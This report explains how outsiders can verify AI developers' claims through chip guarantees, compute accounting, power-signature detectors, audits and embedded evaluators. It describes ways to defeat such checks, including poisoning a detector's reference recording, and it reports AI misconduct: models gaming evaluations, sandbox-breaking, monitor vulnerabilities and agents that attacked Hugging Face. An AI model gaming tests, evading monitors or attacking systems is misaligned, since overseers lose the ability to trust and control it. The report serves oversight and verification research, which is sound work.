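- The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction, and it encrypts and signs what leaves.
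- The secure enclosure surrounds both processors and the chip's memory. If someone tries to open it, it erases the secret keys, and it can also blow tiny fuses that disable the AI chip for good.

Guarantee processors issue receipts, which are signed records of what data a chip processed and how. Suppose M's training used three groups of chips, whose receipts show 4, 3 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A guarantee processor can add these up and sign a new receipt stating that M's training took less than 10^25 FLOP. The verifier sees only that statement, so the developer can keep the layout of its training run secret. An inspector could also add up receipts to account for all of a developer's chips.

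Receipts can also include hashes of the training data. A laboratory could use the same hardware to test M without seeing its weights. The developer wouldn't see the questions, so it couldn't train M to pass the test. Petrie and colleagues cite a prototype of such a test on existing confidential-computing hardware.

Some claims would remain hard to check. A developer could do part of the work on undeclared chips and disguise the results as training data, which would make the FLOP total too low. Petrie and colleagues consider this problem solvable but still open. The hardware also can't detect a user's purpose, so it can't show whether someone searching for weaknesses in a hospital's computer system wants to repair them or exploit them.

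In a companion report, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare four ways to build such a system:

| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Build it into the chip or circuit board | Best security and access to data | Slow, and needs the chip designer's help |
| Add it to existing machines | Faster, and less dependent on the designer | Easier to detach |
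| Change the firmware | No new hardware | The manufacturer must sign the change, and outsiders may struggle to audit a proprietary chip |
| Change the software | Outsiders can write it themselves | Only as secure as the existing hardware |

They estimate that the built-in version would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI development. Adding it to new designs would take 1 to 4 years, and the old chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful. If a manufacturer started at the beginning of 2026, the transition would finish between late 2029 and late 2033. Their target is large-scale deployment by 2027, so an earlier system would have to use one of the other options.

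A promising compromise is to replace the network card, which carries an AI chip's traffic to other machines, with one that contains a guarantee processor. The processor would read the data directly and wouldn't have to rely on the AI chip's reports about itself.

The enclosure can also be simpler if the verifier only wants to know about the past. Petrie and Aarne think it is enough in that case for tampering with a large number of devices to leave visible traces. Verifying a promise about the future requires an enclosure that disables the chip when someone tampers with it, because a government that has decided to break an agreement openly won't mind leaving traces.

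### Why rivals may refuse a common chip

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit training runs, and both install the same verification chip. China may suspect that an American designer has included a way to forge receipts. It may also fear that the chip will leak Chinese companies' secrets or shut down Chinese data centres on command. If the chip comes from a Chinese factory, the United States has the same worries.

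Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design, let both sides monitor production, and require several states to approve any change to the rules. Experts would also take some finished chips apart and compare them with the design. As with replicas, a random sample of a few hundred chips would probably include an altered one if 1% were altered, but the experts would still have to recognise it.

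The hardware may not be trustworthy enough to verify what it runs. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. An attacker could hide a flaw in a design block bought from another company, change the chemical treatment of a few transistors, or substitute a different piece of silicon inside the package. Software updates cannot repair such flaws. Petrie and colleagues themselves think it implausible that anyone could justify complete trust in these devices before the devices are widely used, and they expect early versions to need physical inspections as well.

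Cankaya and colleagues therefore designed their traffic recorder so that the prover and verifier don't have to trust the same processor. It uses passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light into two copies. When the recorder sends hashes to the verifier, the prover receives a copy, recalculates the hashes and confirms that the recorder has sent nothing else. One-way optical parts prevent the prover from interfering with the verifier's copy. Each side uses its own electronics, so the two have to agree only on how the optical parts behave.

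The recorder also has to stop the prover from hiding messages in the traffic. For example, every ordinary internet connection starts with a 32-bit number that should be unpredictable. A prover that chose these numbers for a million connections could smuggle out 4 megabytes. The recorder replaces them with numbers from a coin-flip protocol. In a simple version, the prover commits to a secret random number, the verifier announces another, and the prover then reveals its own. The recorder combines the two, and the result is random as long as one side chose honestly.

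Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. But hashes alone don't show what the data centre computed. Someone has to rerun samples of the work on a separate cluster, and both sides need to be confident that this cluster calculates correctly and leaks nothing. Cankaya and colleagues leave its design to others, and one proposal they cite relies on attestation. That brings back the problem of the common chip, but the cluster's facility could be far smaller than the 100,000-chip data centres the recorder is meant for, and both sides could guard it together.

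## Can compute be accounted for across many sites?

A rival government with no access to M's weights, data or code can still try to count the developer's chips. AI chips come from a few factories, and they draw power and give off heat whatever the developer says. Compute accounting uses these facts to check whether the developer's declared workloads account for all the computation its declared chips could have done.

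Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, and says that they ran at 40% of that peak for 90 days:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

A 5% error in this sum is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so an account that is 95% accurate could miss a training run above that threshold. The error would have to be below about 3.2% to rule out such a run.

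The 40% utilization rate is the hardest number to check. Chips rarely reach their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. If the true rate were 42%, that alone would produce the 5% error. The unused capacity is 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the declared work, so the verifier needs evidence that the chips were waiting and not doing undeclared work. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable rate for a given workload and cluster as an open research problem.

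### From chip logs to six layers

Shavit's training transcripts were one part of a larger design for monitoring compute, which works roughly as follows:

1. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory.
2. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their logs.
3. For each saved copy, the developer has to produce the transcript of a declared training run that would have led to those weights.
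4. Countries that produce chips track them through the supply chain, so that a developer can't leave some of its chips off the inspectors' list.

Saved weights that don't match any declared training run suggest hidden training. As with replicas, inspecting a few hundred randomly chosen chips would probably find such weights if 1% of the chips had logged them.

The precedent for Shavit's design is nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or weapons material, so inspectors have to check how a country uses them. The design needs trustworthy firmware, so it has the same problems as any chip that reports on itself. When Shavit wrote, the industry had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. He acknowledges that these older chips set a lower limit on the size of training run the system can detect.

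Baker and colleagues organise the problem around two goals. The verifier has to confirm that declared work is what the developer says it is and that it follows the rules. The verifier also has to confirm that there is no undeclared work, whether in known data centres, in hidden ones, or on large scattered collections of chips. They propose six layers of evidence, each of which covers both goals:

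| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records traces of what it runs | Rivals may not trust the supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Meters help estimate the total work, and a trusted cluster reruns parts of the declared work | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
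| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between staff accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The group thinks a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. For now, developers could probably get around the three technical layers, but states could set up the other three with relatively little preparation.

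Several layers of verification are better than one only to the extent that they fail independently. Network taps and analogue sensors both send their evidence to a small trusted cluster for analysis, so a flaw in that cluster could defeat both.

### How much work can hide behind a power reading

Hidden work uses energy, but finding it with a power meter is difficult because the energy per operation varies, and the developer controls most of the causes of that variation. Multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying numbers whose bits keep changing, and 8-bit arithmetic takes less than 16-bit. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports that each 16-bit operation on NVIDIA's A100 chip used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while an extra 8-bit operation used as little as 0.51.

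Suppose a developer declares 10^18 16-bit operations. An honest run could use as much as 2.19 megajoules, so the verifier has to accept a reading that high. A developer that arranges the work to use only 1.10 megajoules can spend the difference on something else:

1.09 megajoules ÷ 0.51 picojoules ≈ 2.1 × 10^18 hidden operations

The hidden work would then be twice the declared work, if the chip had time to do it. The study combines the limits on energy and time with the uncertainty about how much power an idle chip draws. It then calculates the most hidden work that a meter can't rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. In the worst case this share is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run faster than 16-bit ones.

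That worst case may be unreachable, since it assumes the developer can make every quantity as favourable as possible at once. In a test, the team hid work equal to at least 41% of the chip's capacity behind a run with the same total energy as an honest one.

Extra information reduces the worst case a great deal. Each row here keeps the assumptions of the rows above it:

| What the verifier also knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
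|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from rerunning it | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles a real language model's calculations | 0.071 |
| The chip was already loaded with work, so its idle power was not at its lowest | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the developer's chips, because a chip run more slowly can do the same operations with less energy. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, the figure stays at about 1, and no method for observing it is ready to deploy.

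Even in the best case, the uncertainty is large at scale. For the 100,000 chips in the calculation above, 5.9% of full capacity over 90 days is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the EU's threshold. This is only an illustration, because the study measured individual A100s and offers no formula for a whole data centre. But it suggests that total energy use alone is far too imprecise to account for the compute used.

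### Recognising training from its current

A fast enough sensor can show what kind of work a chip is doing, even if it can't show how much. Training repeats the same cycle many times, and each cycle's weight update leaves a recognisable pattern in the power supply.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), by Gargiulo and Kulp, tested whether a probe on a single NVIDIA H200 chip could identify what kind of work the chip was doing. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing each on a classifier that had learned only from the other disguises. In three of the four cases, the classifier caught at least 99% of the disguised training.

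The remaining disguise was a diluted form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports a detection rate of 48–88% for it, though a separate test that looked for each weight update raised this to at least 98%. A classifier of this type learns from examples of cheating, so it may miss a new method.

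Kimpson's own detector learns only what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million weights. The detector learned from three kinds of permitted activity: idling, reading prompts and generating text. It then flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five different disguises. In a continuous test, it found all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of honest activity. (At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour.)

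The detector's weak point is its reference recording, which the verifier has to make on the developer's own chips. The detector sets its alarm threshold so that about 5% of the reference windows would exceed it. If the developer secretly trains during about 5% of the recording, the threshold rises to a level that training no longer exceeds. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 windows of training to 340 honest ones cut detection of the hardest disguise from 100% to zero. The detector raised no alarms during honest work, so nothing revealed the fault.

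A verifier can test the detector by running known training and checking that the detector flags it. But the detector here would have passed that test, because it still caught more than 99% of undisguised training. The test works only if the known training is as hard to detect as the training the developer might hide.

The reference also goes out of date. When the detector used a short recording from one day, it wrongly flagged 29% of text generation on other days. Kimpson did not test several chips at once, a large model, or a developer who adjusts the disguise to fool the detector, and he did not include the diluted fine-tuning that caused trouble earlier. The continuous test contained less than half an hour of honest text generation, so the actual rate of false alarms for that activity could be as high as six an hour. A company that serves many models would have to record all of its workloads.

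*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, looks for the same rhythm in a whole data centre's power draw. It models one dominant workload on top of many smaller ones and uses an algorithm that can follow a repeating signal as its frequency drifts. According to Kimpson, this method detects training hidden in declared inference, but so far only in simulated data.

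### Checking traffic and memory

Hidden training on a declared cluster is much less useful if the developer can't get the results out. Cankaya and colleagues designed a traffic recorder to keep such results from leaving the cluster. The recorder doesn't measure compute, but after replaying samples of the recorded work, the verifier can estimate how much chip time all of that work should have taken and compare this with the chip time available.

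Nobody has built the recorder yet, and the team expects some information to leak past it. The largest leak is in the model's replies, where the developer could use the same trick as an intruder smuggling out weights. If the replay allows for small rounding differences, each token can hide about 0.1 bits. For a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would be:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

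In the worst case, where every chip serves customers at full speed and the developer controls every reply, a one-terabyte model would get out in under three days. A developer who faked hardware failures at the normal rate could send out only about 1,000 bits a day. Exact replay would close the leak through replies, so the repeatable arithmetic that helps with training audits would help here too. The recorder does not limit hidden messages sent into the data centre.

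Memory offers a different check. A chip can't train a hidden model without somewhere to keep its weights, so a verifier can fill the memory with random data and see whether everything fits. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how this would work:

1. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random data, which the machine can't compress.
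2. The verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen positions.
3. The machine has to answer within a strict time limit.

If the machine has kept 10% of its memory for a hidden model, it will fail about one question in ten, so a verifier who asks fifty questions would catch it more than 99% of the time. If the machine passes, the verifier also has evidence that it erased its earlier data, since its memory had no room left for that data, and proofs of erasure are based on this idea.

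The time limit is needed because the machine could store the missing data elsewhere. Reading local memory takes around 100 nanoseconds, but fetching data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. A well-placed timer could in principle detect the difference. Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this across a data-centre network, and storage chips may have spare capacity that nobody can wipe.

A full wipe would also interrupt normal service. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours, so the check is best suited to occasional inspections. A developer with a hidden run would have to move the weights off the machines before the wipe, and network taps might record the transfer.

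### MIRI's low-trust design

Cankaya's draft combines these tools into a system for two rival states that don't trust each other's chips. As with the traffic recorder, the verifier randomly picks hashes of the data centre's traffic. The developer must then send the matching data, along with a list of what it claims the data was, to a sealed testing area inside its own building.

That area contains at least three small clusters. The developer trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the third. All three rerun the same work, and no result leaves the area unless their results match. Optical splitters let both sides see exactly what goes out.

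The design can use fast chips that a party does not trust. Suppose the developer claims that a calculation gave the answer 7,341. The verifier's own simple, trusted device sends the inputs to the fast chip but not the claimed answer, so the chip has to do the calculation to produce a match. The trusted device only has to compare the two answers.

A state that wants to cheat in secret fails if it is caught even once, so the system can deter cheating even though the verifier checks only a small random sample. As in training audits, though, a mismatch may be an innocent error. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, and the draft does not specify a procedure.

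Cankaya wants a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but the design is unfinished. Like the traffic recorder, it would need physical monitoring of every building.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

None of these methods applies to a building that the verifier doesn't know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare ways to find such buildings and ask how small a site each can detect.

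Supply-chain records are the best place to start. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. If states tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only at the start of an agreement.

Finding unaccounted-for chips would already be difficult. The research organisation Epoch AI counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the remaining 4.5 million to about a million. A million H100s running at 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours. No one is likely to hide them all in one place, but the unexplained remainder would have to be much smaller than a million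 to rule out a hidden training run of that size. Sales records also show only who owns the chips, not where they are.

Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of its size. Smaller sites blend in. The last column of this table uses the same 40% rate:

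| H100s at the site | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or very large chillers | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | About 9½ months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 8 years |

A site with 1,000 chips could exceed the EU's compute threshold in less than a year and still look like an ordinary commercial building. The evidence for the 10-megawatt detection limit is thin because it comes mostly from one image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

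Electricity records have similar limits. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, which inspectors could check one by one, but the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. Factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, so steady power use doesn't identify an AI site. The utility would also have to cooperate, and it might not if its own government were hiding the chips.

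Employees can reveal a hidden site. Suppose 200 employees know about one, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 87%. With 20 employees it falls to 18%, and it would fall further if a government picked its most loyal staff. Whistleblowers and interviews are therefore also more useful for detecting large projects than small ones.

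Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least about 10,000 H100s can mostly be detected if nobody is deliberately hiding them. If a state is actively hiding sites, nobody can rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of known chips does.

### Training across weakly connected sites

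A developer can also spread a training run across several smaller sites. Chips in an ordinary training run exchange their gradients after every step. For a model with 100 billion weights, the gradients take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. If a step took ten seconds, the sites would need connections of at least 160 gigabits per second.

DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The sites then combine their changes, and all continue from the combined model. In tests with eight groups of chips and small language models, DiLoCo performed as well as ordinary training while using 500 times less communication. The same reduction would bring the 160 gigabits per second down to about 0.3, which an ordinary business connection can carry. Later versions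 compress the changes and spread the exchange over time.

Splitting a training run across many sites undermines any method that relies on finding large buildings. Eight containers with 100 H100s each could together perform 10^25 FLOP in about a year, if the slow connections between them didn't reduce their efficiency. None would need cooling equipment that a satellite could recognise. The run would still need 800 chips, so supply-chain records would be no less useful than for a single site, but 800 is a tiny share of the chips that nobody has traced. More sites also mean more staff, suppliers and leases, any of which could reveal the project.

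Declared sites are easier to control, because traffic recorders would capture the exchanges between them. A developer could try to disguise an exchange or send it through the leak in the model's replies. Sending 200 gigabytes through that leak at 40 million bits per second would take about 11 hours. That might be too slow for DiLoCo as tested, but better compression would shorten the transfer.

The largest public projects of this kind are still small. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the biggest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as the leading data-centre runs, but their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading runs. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about five years. These projects often rely on volunteers with ordinary connections, so they are a poor guide to what a government could do with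 private fibre between a dozen sites.

### What a complete account leaves out

A verifier that overcame all of this and accounted for every chip would know how much compute went into M, but not what M does. Four proposed international agreements would cap training compute at 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27 FLOP. This wide range suggests that nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and that amount changes as training methods improve.

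Cankaya argues that totals such as training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, are little help in checking whether a developer follows more specific rules. For example, an agreement might allow only approved models, or forbid using them for fraud. An approved model uses about the same compute to write a fraudulent email as an honest one.

Small amounts of compute can also have large effects. The proposal with the 10^24 limit bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model, which is 0.03% of the total in the worked sum. No accounting method described here is nearly that precise. A stolen model needs no training, and as Shavit notes, anyone with a copy of the weights can run them on consumer hardware that the system was never meant to count.

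## What do today's disclosures and audits let outsiders check?

Most of the methods described so far are proposals or prototypes. When a developer releases a new commercial model, the public receives a system card, a document describing the model's abilities, its risks and the tests the developer ran. Customers can test some of these claims, but others concern models and records that never leave the company. For those, readers have to trust the developer or an evaluator to whom the developer has given access.

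### Sorting a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, opens with a summary of its findings. Some of the main ones can be sorted by who is able to test them:

| Claim about Opus 5.5 | Who can test it | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| It is better than Opus 5 at coding and mathematics | Any customer | Access to both models |
| It rarely refuses harmless requests | Any customer | A few hundred ordinary requests |
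| It is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers | An outside evaluator, in part | Hard research tasks and, ideally, early access |
| With reduced safety training, it is slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 at running a simulated influence campaign | Anthropic | A version that customers can't use |
| Internal measures show no sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of development due to AI | Anthropic | The company's own records |

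A customer can estimate how often Opus 5.5 refuses harmless requests, but the claim that it does so "rarely" doesn't specify what rate would make it false. Claims with numbers can also be hard to disprove. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) promises output "up to 30% faster" than the previous versions, and a customer who measures a 5% improvement hasn't disproved that. Customers can easily check the price on the same page, $8 per million input tokens, against their bills.

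A customer's results can also differ from the card even when the developer reported its own results honestly. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* points out that a model's performance depends on its harness, which affects how it uses tools and recovers from mistakes. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in its commercial service, so customers who repeat those tests through that service are testing a different system.

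Outsiders may even be testing a different model from the one they chose. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. When Fable blocks a biology request, Anthropic serves a reply from Opus 5 instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A scientist testing Fable's knowledge of biology could therefore end up grading some answers that came from Opus 5.

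Outsiders can still make useful comparisons between developers. The startup Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios to measure how often they exploited gaps in the scoring instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With so few scenarios, the difference between the first two may not carry over to other tasks, but Gemini's rate is much higher than either. Gray Swan funds its public assessments and controls the conclusions. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested public models and concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring ability from outside is getting harder.

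On the third claim in the table, Anthropic adds that the results of external testing matched its own judgement. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 on the same day, which gives readers a second account, but they usually can't see all the evidence behind such accounts. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. Anthropic showed METR some of this evidence but left it out of the report, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was justified. Because the public can't check that evidence, it has to trust METR as well as Anthropic.

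Developers can also withdraw access. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Help Net Security reports that in November the institute did test the model behind Fable and Mythos 5.2 before release, alongside METR and a group called Frontier Design.

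The last claim in the table shows why the developer's own statement may not be enough. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a more recent internal model, so it does not contradict the September card. But Anthropic made a similar statement about Mythos 5.2, whose abilities are fairly close to that model's, and thezvi objected that Anthropic could not be confident of it. The objection is fair, because an estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 can't show that the true figure is below 2, though it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong either.

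Unfavourable statements in a system card deserve more weight than reassuring ones. Anthropic admits that Opus 5.5, tested without its production safeguards, refused malicious security requests less often than any other model it evaluated. A developer whose model refused more of them would have no obvious reason to write this, so the admission is strong evidence. Admissions of dangerous ability are somewhat weaker evidence because they can also serve as advertising. OpenAI declared GPT-6.2 Astra its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi gives the company credit for admitting this, but customers also learn from the statement that the model is very capable.

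### What the rules require

| Rule | What developers provide | Who may check it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A public summary of training data, and technical documents on request | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and reports of serious incidents | State officials |
| California's AB 2013 | A public, high-level description of training datasets | The law names no inspector |
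| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent audit every year, from 2028 | The auditor |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Internal controls, an outside assessment and board oversight | An auditor or evaluator who works with the company |

In the EU's template for the training-data summary, developers are asked to list the main types of source and, for scraped text, the top 10% of websites by amount of content taken. The novelist could learn that M's developer scraped a certain large website, but not whether M trained on her book. The Act's preamble says the EU's AI Office should not check copyright compliance work by work.

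The Commission can see far more than the public. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an evaluation, it can require access to the model through an interface or to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts. These powers could let the Commission test some claims that customers can't, although each method's technical limits would still apply.

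California relies mostly on documents that developers write. Under SB 53, the largest developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The law forbids materially false statements about such risks, protects whistleblowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't require an audit. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. M's declared 10^25 FLOP would put it outside the law, but outsiders can't easily check that figure.

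President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

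1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

In the first commitment, the companies promise that their models will not hack into computer systems or gain access that nobody intended them to have. This is specific enough to test, because one confirmed hack would break the promise, but a phrase like "robust internal controls" is too vague. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could both comply after very different audits. The text leaves open whether governments should later turn the steps into law.

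An earlier federal scheme is also voluntary. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that set up government reviews of frontier models before release. By early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay on five things AI legislation should include, according to thezvi.

### Grades of audit

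The phrase "independently audited" could describe two weeks of queries or a year of work inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that distinguish audits by how long the auditors have, what they can see and how confident they can be in their conclusions.

An AAL-1 audit examines one AI system, typically over a few weeks. The auditors can query several versions of the model with different settings, and they receive limited private information about the system and related decisions. For M, they could compare the released version with earlier ones, but they would still depend heavily on the developer's account of its training.

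An AAL-2 audit takes months and also covers the company's wider practices. The auditors get partial access to the system's internals, some of the training data, records of past incidents and unredacted safety cases (the developer's full arguments that a system is safe). They also do some continuous monitoring and interview staff in several departments. These sources can contradict one another. If M's safety case describes a filter as always on, an interview with an engineer or an incident record might show that it was sometimes off.

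The group thought the first level could be reached immediately and expected the second to become feasible by about mid-2026, if companies invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. The highest level is continuous verification meant to work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. No current arrangement is claimed to reach that level.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. They would observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

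Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already set a more limited precedent by giving METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This access included raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while it reasons.

Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Accenture is Anthropic's business partner, and Anthropic will pay for its evaluation work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

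In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture as still off limits. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

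This is close to what Amodei promised, but only for METR. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top tier. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

| Evaluator | What it will assess | Notable terms |
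|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using interpretability | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

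Apollo will test four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

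thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging, they can speak only to certain people, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. On these terms the criticism is right, since an employee on a safety team would face none of those limits. Evaluators with narrow access can still find real problems. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents.

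What evaluators learn also depends on whether staff feel free to talk to them. OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

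### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

In the July 2026 hacking incident, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the evidence they had, so it is a useful example of how outsiders can reconstruct what a distributed system did.

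The investigators worked mainly from two sets of records supplied by OpenAI. The first was a copy of the agents' main message board, with 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. The investigators could request more data and question researchers, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

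OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and initially provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the last visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for the message board's address.

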